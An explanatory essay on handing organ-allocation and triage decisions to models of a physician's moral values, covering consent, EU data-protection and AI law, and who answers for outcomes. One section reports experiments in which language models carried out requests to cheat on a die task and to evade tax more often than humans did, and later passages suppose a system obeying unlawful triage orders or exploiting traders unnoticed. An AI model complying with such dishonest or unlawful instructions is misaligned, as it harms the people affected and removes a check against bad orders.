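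### What else could authorise the system

The patients could consent themselves, perhaps by accepting a general policy when they join the waiting list. Their consent would be genuine only if those who refused kept their place and had a human decide instead. But one decision covers everybody competing for the organ, so a single refusal means a human must decide the whole case. If 5% of patients refuse and ten compete for each kidney, at least one will have refused in about 40% of cases (1 − 0.95¹⁰). With 20 patients, the figure is 64%. This kind of consent could authorise a physician as well as a model, provided the policy named which would decide, but casualties who arrive unconscious can't give it.

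A fair public procedure doesn't need everyone's agreement. A transplant network could publish a proposed model, invite objections, answer them, test the model for discrimination and provide a way to appeal. Patients who lost could still dislike the result, but they would have a reason to accept it. The same procedure could authorise a physician to use discretion, and might limit that discretion. But once the network had adopted a physician's weights through this procedure, they would in effect be its policy, and it would have to justify them on grounds other than whose they were.

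Supporters might instead argue that the patients would have agreed if anyone had asked. Imagine 100 younger and 100 older patients, with 100 kidneys on offer. At present, ten kidneys go to waste because no physician is free, and the other 90 are split equally, so every patient has a 45% chance. The delegate would use all 100 kidneys but give 60 to younger patients and 40 to older ones:

| | Chance now | Chance with the delegate |
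|---|---|---|
| Younger patients | 45% | 60% |
| Older patients | 45% | 40% |
| Someone who doesn't know which group they will be in | 45% | 50% |

Someone who didn't know their age would accept the delegate, but a 70-year-old thinking only of their own chances would not. Whether "everyone would agree to" the arrangement therefore depends on how much the imagined patients know about themselves. Hypothetical consent is better as a test of whether a rule is reasonable than as a substitute for permission, because nobody is bound by an agreement they never made. Here it also supports the extra kidneys more than it supports the model, because a second physician on the night shift, or a points table that split all 100 equally, would give everyone a 50% chance.

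The most practical basis for using such a model is the institution's existing authority. Hospitals and transplant networks allocate organs through committees, physicians and software, and they generally aren't expected to get patients' consent for each new tool. But a model that can't detect unusual facts, respond to objections or explain its choice shouldn't automatically be given a physician's discretion, even if it would have chosen the same patient. The institution would need to show that the model makes up for these limits in some other way, or approve the model as a fixed policy through its usual procedure.

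### How EU law treats automated decisions

Article 22 of the GDPR gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing that has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The leading case is *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), decided by the EU's Court of Justice. A lender had refused a woman a loan after the German credit agency SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. SCHUFA told her her score and described its method in broad terms, but it kept the weights secret and said that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

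The court disagreed, holding that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a poor score led banks to refuse a loan in almost all cases. Verfassungsblog (2023), a forum for legal commentary, points out that this factual finding turned the score into a decision. The judges also worried about a gap in protection. If the bank alone had made a decision, SCHUFA wouldn't have had to explain the score, and the bank couldn't have, because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

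A company that ranks patients using a model of a physician's moral values might be making the decision itself if the hospital nearly always follows the ranking. Calling the system an adviser would do little to change that if a nurse confirmed every suggestion.

The CJEU also read Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person affected never complains. The exceptions are when the decision is necessary for a contract with that person, when EU or national law authorises it with suitable safeguards, or when the person explicitly consents. Consent must come from the person the decision is about, so in the kidney case it would have to come from the patients. The physician's consent could provide a legal ground for processing the physician's own answers, but it wouldn't lift the prohibition for decisions about the patients.

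Automated decisions may use health data only with explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, so a contract alone isn't enough. Article 22 has no exception for emergencies, although the GDPR elsewhere allows organisations to process personal data to protect someone's vital interests. An EU hospital that wanted a delegate to choose between unconscious patients would therefore need a specific law permitting it. Under the GDPR's explanatory text, such automated decisions should not concern children.

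Where the exception is consent or a contract, the person must at least be able to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. These rights are hard to use when a kidney has to be accepted within an hour, and a successful challenge can't recover a kidney that surgeons have already transplanted. A hospital could let patients check the facts about them and object to the criteria when they join the list. These rules don't stop a physician from making the same choice personally, so the law can allow a physician's decision but prohibit a machine from making the identical one.

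The European Commission has proposed making automated decisions easier. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of the Austrian Chamber of Labour, criticised the proposal for moving away from a general ban. An April 2026 compromise text, described in the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), kept the prohibition and its limited exceptions. It also clarified that an automated decision can be necessary for a contract even if a human could have made it, which would matter more for loans than for kidney allocation. The member states agreed a negotiating position in October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that negotiations will begin only once the European Parliament has its own position, so the existing Article 22 still applies.

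### What patients should be told

The GDPR requires organizations to tell people subject to such decisions that the decision is automated, and to give them "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the decision's likely consequences. There is a moral case for the same duty where the GDPR doesn't apply, because a patient who doesn't know a model ranked them can't point out that their file wrongly records heavy drinking, or argue that drinking shouldn't count at all.

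Patients should also know what kind of values the model contains. A good letter to them would say that the model came from one physician's judgements, list the facts it considers and their weights, and explain how to appeal. A letter saying only that "an AI system" ranked the patients would not tell them that one physician's opinion about age had decided the matter.

It is less clear whether the hospital should name the physician. A patient might have a good reason to ask, such as a past dispute with that physician. But naming the physician could expose them to anger over a choice they didn't make, or to pressure from patients who want the model changed. The hospital could instead give the name to an independent reviewer, who would check for conflicts of interest and tell the patient the result. If the model's weights had become official policy, the name would matter much less.

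The people who delegate need this information too. Dstl told the participants in its trial only afterwards that the lead medic was an AI. This was reasonable in a simulation, because it let researchers study the effect of shared priorities without people's attitudes to machines affecting the results. But participants who were willing to delegate had agreed to rely on what seemed to be a colleague. They might have refused a machine with identical priorities, for example because they thought a human should decide. An army that wanted to use such a system would have to tell its medics that it was an AI and ask them again.

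Casualties often can't be notified before treatment. An army or ambulance service could publish its policy in advance, record when a model set the order of treatment, and tell survivors and families afterwards. Notice after treatment comes too late to give casualties a choice, but it would let them challenge the policy before the system is used on someone else.

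## Who answers for the decision

When a casualty dies waiting for treatment and the family learns that a system set the order, they will ask who is responsible. They may want to know who caused the death, who is to blame, who owes them an explanation or who should compensate them, and each question may have a different answer.

Porter, Ryan and colleagues (2023), in *Unravelling Responsibility for AI*, count someone as a cause if they were a necessary part of a set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome. In the kidney case, this broad definition covers the physician whose answers supplied the weights, the designer who fitted them, the hospital that switched the system on and the clerk who typed in the patients' details.

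A person can be blamed for a decision only if they are responsible for it. *The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) holds that this requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose freely between alternatives. A hospital can owe an explanation even if nobody is to blame. *Bad, mad, and cooked* (2022), a paper on civilian harm in war, cites a declaration that treats responsibility as a relationship, so we should ask to whom a person is responsible as well as for what. Compensation can also come from someone who did nothing wrong. *What's my role?* (2024) points out that people can be vicariously responsible for harm they did not help to cause, as when employers have to pay for their employees' mistakes, which they often do.

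Suppose the clerk enters "skin cancer in remission" in the wrong patient's file, and that patient loses the kidney because of it. The clerk helped cause the loss and may be to blame. The physician who gave weight to past cancer also helped cause it but did nothing wrong. The hospital owes the patient an explanation and probably compensation. The system helped cause the loss too, but Porter and colleagues argue that AI systems can be given tasks without having duties, and can't be morally responsible because they can't choose to act differently.

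### "It decided as I would have"

A physician whose model gave the kidney to the 30-year-old might reason like this:

1. The system decided as I would have.
2. So the decision expresses my values.
3. So the decision is mine to answer for.

A hospital might welcome this argument because it attributes to a doctor a decision that no doctor made. But the match between the system and the physician is not enough to support any step of the argument.

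The opening claim is about these two patients, so a good average score doesn't establish it. The physician's agreement after seeing the result doesn't establish it either, because a physician who could have chosen either patient may find either choice reasonable. A better test is to give the physician both files without revealing the system's choice.

A system's decision may not express the physician's values even if the physician would pick the same patient, since a coin flip could also have picked that patient. The physician's values must have shaped the decision, so that the system would have chosen differently if those values had been sufficiently different. A model fitted to the physician's answers can meet this condition, because different answers would have produced different weights, but a general language model that merely happens to agree with the physician does not.

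The weakest step is the one from saying that a decision expresses a person's values to saying that the person must answer for it. Suppose a woman's sister, who knows her taste perfectly, orders a sofa on the woman's credit card without asking. The sofa expresses the woman's taste, and she may love it, but she isn't answerable for buying it. People also answer for decisions that don't express their values, as the head of a department does when a colleague follows a policy the head voted against. People are usually answerable because of something they did, agreed to or took on as part of their job.

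Suppose the model was right about the values of the physician, who was asleep at home and never saw the patients. If the hospital built the model from old records without asking, the physician has nothing to answer for, even if they agree with the choice. If the physician approved the model for night-time offers, they share responsibility for that approval and can reasonably be asked to defend the weight on age. But they can't say that they considered these two people. If the 70-year-old's family asks whether any doctor looked at the case, the answer is no. A doctor might have spotted a note saying that the younger patient had stopped taking medication, so the physician might be wrong to say they would have made the same choice.

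Suppose the physician had approved the linear model described earlier, which gave a kidney to a 40-year-old over a 55-year-old because of an age gap that the physician considers irrelevant. By the physician's argument, this decision isn't theirs, because they would have chosen differently. But if the hospital had told them that the model was wrong on 40% of contested questions, the chance of at least one error in ten such cases was 99.4% (1 − 0.6¹⁰). By approving the model, the physician accepted that some patients would miss out on a kidney this way, and they must be able to say why that was acceptable. If the hospital had mentioned only the model's 91% overall score, most of the blame would fall on the hospital.

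The physician is therefore more accountable for an approved model that misrepresents their values than for an unauthorised model that represents them accurately. The model's similarity to the physician still matters for explaining a decision, because the person modelled is often the best person to explain the values behind it.

Similarity between a machine and the person overseeing it may also make oversight worse. *The Proxy Agency Moral Shield*, an anonymous draft paper, describes a hypothetical investor whose trading software has learned from three years of her decisions. The software starts exploiting less-informed traders. She can see the trades, but they feel like her own competent strategy, so she doesn't stop them. The paper's predictions are untested. If they are right, a physician would be a poor choice as the only reviewer of their own model, and the hospital should add a colleague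 with different priorities.

### The responsibility gap

Matthias writes that the manufacturer of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave and is responsible if it doesn't meet that specification. An operator who uses the machine as specified takes responsibility for the results. This arrangement doesn't work when a machine changes its own rules as it runs. Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns traffic patterns in an office tower and one day leaves an executive waiting for half an hour. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, and nobody in the building controlled it. Matthias calls such cases a responsibility gap, because nobody has enough control over the machine's action to take responsibility for it.

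One of Matthias's examples, which is close to allocation, is a program that diagnoses lung cancer in places without an experienced pathologist. Its designers made it very unlikely to miss a cancer, so it more often frightens healthy people with a false diagnosis. Matthias considers having an expert check each result, but rejects this because the program exists for places that have no expert. A hospital that uses a delegate because no physician is free has the same problem.

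However, the responsibility gap depends on the type of model. Matthias distinguishes neural networks, whose stored information nobody can inspect directly, from systems whose rules people can read. A linear model with three fixed weights is readable. Anyone with the weights can work out in advance which of two patients it will choose, so the hospital can't claim that the result was unforeseeable. That claim is more plausible for a language model or any model that keeps learning from new cases. So a hospital that wants clear responsibility has a reason to choose the simpler model and keep it unchanged between approvals.

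Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*, develops the problem for war. He imagines an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. It hasn't malfunctioned, and it has reasons of its own, such as avoiding the cost of guarding prisoners. Sparrow considers three candidates for blame:

- The programmers may have warned the army that the aircraft could attack the wrong targets. If it also learns from experience, blaming them is like blaming parents for what their grown-up children do.
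- The commanding officer accepted a risk by sending it out, as an officer does when firing artillery that may miss. But the more the aircraft chooses its own targets, the less fair it is to blame the officer for those choices.
- The machine can't be a proper target of punishment unless it can suffer, and it is hard to imagine that it could.

Sparrow concludes that using such weapons would be unethical. He argues that respect for enemies requires someone to be answerable for each death, and that grieving relatives are entitled to know who was responsible and why. Although failing to treat someone is different from bombing them, the relatives of a casualty whom a triage system left until last have a similar claim.

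A moral-value model differs from Sparrow's aircraft because its designers intend it to act on a medic's reasons rather than its own. If it does so reliably, the medic can predict its choices better than those of a system with unfamiliar priorities, which narrows the responsibility gap. If it often departs from the medic's reasons, the medic may be more surprised than someone who never expected the system to choose as they would.

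Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, answers Sparrow by considering the whole chain of command rather than looking for one culprit. Politicians, senior commanders and officers in the field all shape how an army uses a weapon, so each can be responsible for their own part. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* also argues that autonomous systems need not create a responsibility gap, and that such a gap isn't necessarily a problem. The second claim is plausible for blame, since some accidents are nobody's fault. But the injured person may still need money and the family an explanation, so a hospital should decide in advance who will provide them.

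### Tracing responsibility back to the choice to delegate

A drunk driver who hits a child may have had little control or awareness at that moment, but people still hold the driver responsible because the driver chose to drink and then drive. *Moral responsibility for unforeseen harms caused by autonomous systems* (Porter, 2021) applies this reasoning to people who hand decisions to machines. They knowingly gave up control, so they can't use its loss as an excuse.

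When a machine decides in a person's place, the results can be judged morally as if the people who authorised it had acted themselves. Porter finds such authorisation at three levels: a user hands over the task, a regulator approves the system, and developers set the limits within which it works. This differs from merely starting something, which doesn't make a person responsible for everything that follows. As Porter notes, someone who organises a cricket match isn't responsible when the ball knocks out a fielder.

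That alone doesn't make them blameworthy. In Porter's view, they are to blame if they were negligent or if the purpose of using the system didn't justify the risk to others. Suppose a hospital loses ten kidneys a year because no physician is free at night. Saving those kidneys could justify using a delegate that sometimes departs from its physician's views. It would be much harder to justify using one to avoid paying for a night shift the hospital could easily afford.

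The modelled person has no obvious place in this scheme. A physician who only answered questions about fictional patients didn't hand over the task, approve the system or set its limits, even though the system now decides in their place. The physician delegates only by doing something more, such as approving the model for use or switching it on before going home.

Porter's account explains well why these people can't refuse to answer questions about the result. Treating them as if they had acted personally is a less convincing guide to how much blame they deserve. A medic who knowingly puts foreign casualties last is acting on prejudice. If an army's triage system puts them last because it learned to use language as a stand-in for nationality, the army's fault may instead be careless testing.

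Tracing can also lead to the wrong person. In Thoma's rescue example, a designer who controls a hundred systems has good reason to make them gamble, because gambling saves more people overall. If one system gambles and saves nobody when it could have saved one person for certain, the local coordinator has to face that person's family, but the justification depends on what happens across all hundred systems. Thoma thinks it would be unfair to hold the coordinator responsible for a choice that makes sense only from the designer's standpoint. She grants that users usually decide whether to deploy a system and may know how it will behave. Still, a coordinator could accept responsibility for using the system while denying responsibility for its attitude to risk.

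People may also unfairly blame the designer for a total that came from the coordinators' own cautious settings. Thoma argues that people who will be held responsible have some claim to have the decision framed from their own point of view, but that not all such claims can be met at once. One practical response is for each party to explain what it controlled. Whoever set the attitude to risk should explain it to the family, and the coordinator should explain why the centre used the system that night.

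Luck makes compensation even harder to divide. Thoma cites Hevelke and Nida-Rümelin, who argue that it may be unfair to hold users responsible only if their machines happen to meet a dangerous situation, when others used identical machines in the same way. They favour holding all the users responsible as a group. If a hundred hospitals run the same model and one faces a £500,000 claim, a shared fund would cost each of them £5,000. Such a fund works well for compensation, but a hundred hospitals can't jointly explain the decision to a family.

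### The moral crumple zone

In practice, people may blame whoever was nearest. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, analysed several high-profile accidents involving automated systems and their media coverage. She introduced the term "moral crumple zone" for cases in which people wrongly attribute responsibility to a human who had limited control. EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, explains that a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver, whereas a moral crumple zone protects the technology at the expense of the nearest human operator.

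The nurse who has one minute to confirm each of the delegate's choices is in this position. If reading two files properly takes ten minutes, the nurse can't catch most mistakes. After a bad decision, the hospital's log will still contain a qualified staff member's approval. Porter, Ryan and colleagues propose that a task should be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and compatible with the person's other duties. The nurse's task is not achievable, and it is also incompatible with the nurse's other duties if other patients need attention during that minute.

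The hospital can give the nurse enough time, information and authority to reject a choice, or it can remove the confirmation step and take responsibility for an automated decision. Keeping the step without giving the nurse enough time is worse than either option, because the decision then looks supervised when it isn't. Not every operator who gets blamed is a crumple zone, though. A nurse who had ten minutes and ignored an obvious error in the file would deserve some of the blame.

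Modelling a person's moral values adds someone else who could be blamed for a decision they did not control. If the hospital calls its system "Dr Khan's model", a family may well blame Dr Khan, who was not at the hospital and may never have agreed to that use.

### Vague instructions make misconduct easier

Delegation can also change what people are willing to ask for. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (*Nature*, 2025). Participants privately saw ten die rolls and earned one US cent for each point they reported, so honest reports would earn 35 cents on average and reporting a six every time would earn 60.

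In one study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to delegate to a machine in one of three ways:

| Who reports | What the participant does | Honest participants |
|---|---|---|
| The participant | Reports each roll | About 95% |
| Machine following rules | States what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Machine learning from examples | Picks one of three sets of past reports, from honest to all sixes | About 50% |
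| Machine pursuing a goal | Sets a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

In a further study of 801 people, those in the machine groups could choose whether to delegate. About half delegated, and their honesty followed almost the same pattern. Köbis and colleagues think giving a machine examples or goals makes cheating easier because people don't have to spell out the dishonest act, even to themselves.

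The lowest figure needs careful interpretation because only one of the dial's seven positions counted as honest. People who set it at random would have been honest 14% of the time. The results held when the researchers changed the dial's labels and when they analysed the size of the reported rolls, so the wording and categories don't explain everything. But some participants may have picked a middle setting without deciding to cheat. That is still a concern for institutions, because a vague control can lead to misconduct through carelessness as well as intent.

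The researchers then had 390 people write instructions in ordinary language for both human and machine agents, and recruited 975 others to be the human agents. The writers classified about 25% of their own instructions as asking for some cheating, and this share did not clearly differ between instructions for humans and for machines. Köbis and colleagues report that human agents carried out roughly 25% to 40% of requests for full cheating across this die task and one about evading tax, although refusing cost them money. Four language models complied more often, carrying out about 60% of such requests in the tax task and 95% in the die task.

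An explicit ban on misreporting the rolls, added to the end of the user's instructions, helped more than a general reminder about fairness and integrity. The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so current systems may behave differently.

Some of this plausibly carries over to moral allocation. Few managers would write a rule that puts poor patients last, but a manager could get a similar result by telling a system to maximise successful transplants, if poor patients more often miss check-ups and lose their new kidneys. Choosing whom to model works like choosing a set of examples. A manager who knows how each physician tends to decide can pick the one whose habits suit the hospital, then describe the result as clinical judgement. In an additional experiment, participants who chose agents based on their past reports preferred dishonest ones, especially when the agents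 were machines.

The findings about obedience may matter more. A system may follow an order that a medic might refuse, such as leaving wounded enemies until last. If it does, the army loses one of its protections against bad orders. The tests of warnings give some reason to write specific prohibitions, such as never ranking casualties by nationality, instead of telling a system to be fair.

The percentages from these experiments don't carry over to kidney allocation. A die roll has one correct report, whereas people can honestly disagree about who should get a kidney. Participants gained money by cheating, but a physician usually gains nothing personally from favouring the 30-year-old. Cheating in the die task harmed no identifiable person, though false reports in the tax task reduced a donation to the Red Cross. Professional training and seeing the patient might also make physicians more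 careful than online participants playing for cents. The experiments support making people state the criteria they want a system to use, but can't show how often hospitals would abuse a vague goal.

### The law in late 2026

The EU AI Act puts its strictest duties for permitted systems on those it classes as high-risk. The list in Annex III includes systems that triage patients in emergency healthcare and systems that public authorities use to judge who is eligible for essential services, including healthcare. A civilian triage delegate is therefore covered, but the list doesn't mention organ allocation. The eligibility entry may not cover it either, because choosing between two patients who both qualify for a kidney is arguably a question of priority. An organ allocation system could still be high-risk if it counts as a medical device that needs an independent safety assessment.

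As Porter, Ryan and colleagues note, producers of high-risk systems must assess whether those systems meet the act's requirements before deployment. Article 14 also requires them to design the systems so that people can oversee them effectively, which includes understanding their limits, not relying on them too much, and being able to override or stop them. The organisation using a system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The act doesn't require a person to approve every output, but giving a nurse only one minute to review each case would be a poor way to comply.

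Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation if a decision based on a listed high-risk system significantly affects them and they believe it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must cover the system's role and the main elements of the decision. This right doesn't extend to systems that are high-risk only because they are medical devices, so a patient's right to an explanation could depend on whether a kidney allocation system is on the list.

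The high-risk duties were due to start applying in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2, 2027 for listed uses and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Hospitals still have to follow data protection, medical device and discrimination law.

The act doesn't apply to systems used exclusively for military purposes, so it doesn't cover an army's triage delegate, though the Geneva Conventions still apply to the army. The act would cover the same software if a civilian ambulance service used it after an earthquake.

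The AI Act doesn't give an injured patient a right to compensation. In 2022, the European Commission proposed an AI liability directive that would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk systems and, in some cases, presume that a company's fault had caused the system's output. The Commission withdrew it in 2025 because it saw no prospect of agreement. A revised directive on defective products expressly covers software and will apply to products sold after December 9, 2026. Patients won't have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but they will generally have to show that the product was defective and caused their injury. If a model ranked two patients exactly as intended, the one who wasn't chosen would have difficulty showing that it was defective.

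Malpractice law varies between countries, but a patient usually has to show that a professional fell below the standard of competent colleagues and so caused harm. A physician on duty could breach that standard by following a system's choice despite an obvious error in the file. A modelled physician who had no dealings with the patient may not have owed that patient a duty of care. The patient would be more likely to sue the hospital, which can be liable for its employees' negligence and for its own failures, such as using a model without testing it. If the criteria were lawful and the facts were correct, a patient who lost a close decision would probably have no claim.

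Command responsibility fits a delegate less well. Commanders can be criminally liable for crimes by forces under their control if they knew or should have known about them and failed to take reasonable steps to prevent or punish them. The doctrine assumes that a subordinate committed a crime, and a machine can't form criminal intent. An officer who deployed a system knowing it would leave wounded enemies without care could instead be liable for deploying it, if the breach was serious enough to be a crime. If nobody knew of or intended the breach, it may be that no one is criminally liable, but the state would still be responsible for breaking the Conventions.

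### What an accountable arrangement would record

Investigators can only trace responsibility if someone wrote down who decided what. For each decision by the kidney delegate, a hospital could keep a record like this:

| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Whose values | One of the hospital's physicians, who agreed on March 3 to the model's use for night-time kidney offers |
| Version | Version 4, in which the physician halved the weight on drinking; version 3 kept for comparison |
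| Known errors | Matched the physician's usual answer on 198 of 200 easy questions and 30 of 50 contested ones; ignores time on dialysis |
| Approval | The transplant committee, on April 20, for one year; the chair answers for the approval |
| The decision | The facts used about each patient, both scores, the time, and whether anyone reviewed the files |
| Challenge | The name of an independent reviewer, and the deadline for a reply |

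The error rate should appear as counts, because a percentage can look more certain than it is. A score of 30 out of 50 is 60%, but the true rate could plausibly be from about 46% to 74%. The version matters because a physician who approved version 3 hasn't necessarily approved later changes.

A patient should be able to dispute the facts, the use of the model or the criteria themselves. Disputes about facts are the easiest to settle, because a reviewer can rerun the same version of the model with the correct information, which nobody can do with a physician's decision. If the 30-year-old's file wrongly listed past skin cancer, the weights from the public survey would give the 30-year-old a log score of −3.26 and the 70-year-old −2.42, so the 70-year-old would get the kidney. Correcting the error would raise the 30-year-old's score to −2.03, enough to get the kidney instead. If the same mistake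 were in the 70-year-old's file, correcting it would raise that patient's score from −3.65 to −2.42, still below the 30-year-old's. The hospital would owe either patient a correction and an apology, but only the 30-year-old could show that the mistake changed who got the kidney.

Disputes about how the model was used depend on the rest of the record. If the committee approved the model for night-time offers and the hospital used it at noon with two physicians free, the patient has a valid complaint even if the ranking was right. Disputes about the criteria should go to people who can change those criteria, since a reviewer who can only check the calculation can't answer a patient who says that age shouldn't count.

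The hospital also has to decide what a patient receives if their challenge succeeds after surgeons have transplanted the kidney into someone else. It could pay compensation or give the patient priority for the next suitable organ, but priority would push back another patient who had no part in the mistake. The transplant network should therefore settle that policy before the system makes its first choice, and publish it with the waiting list rules.
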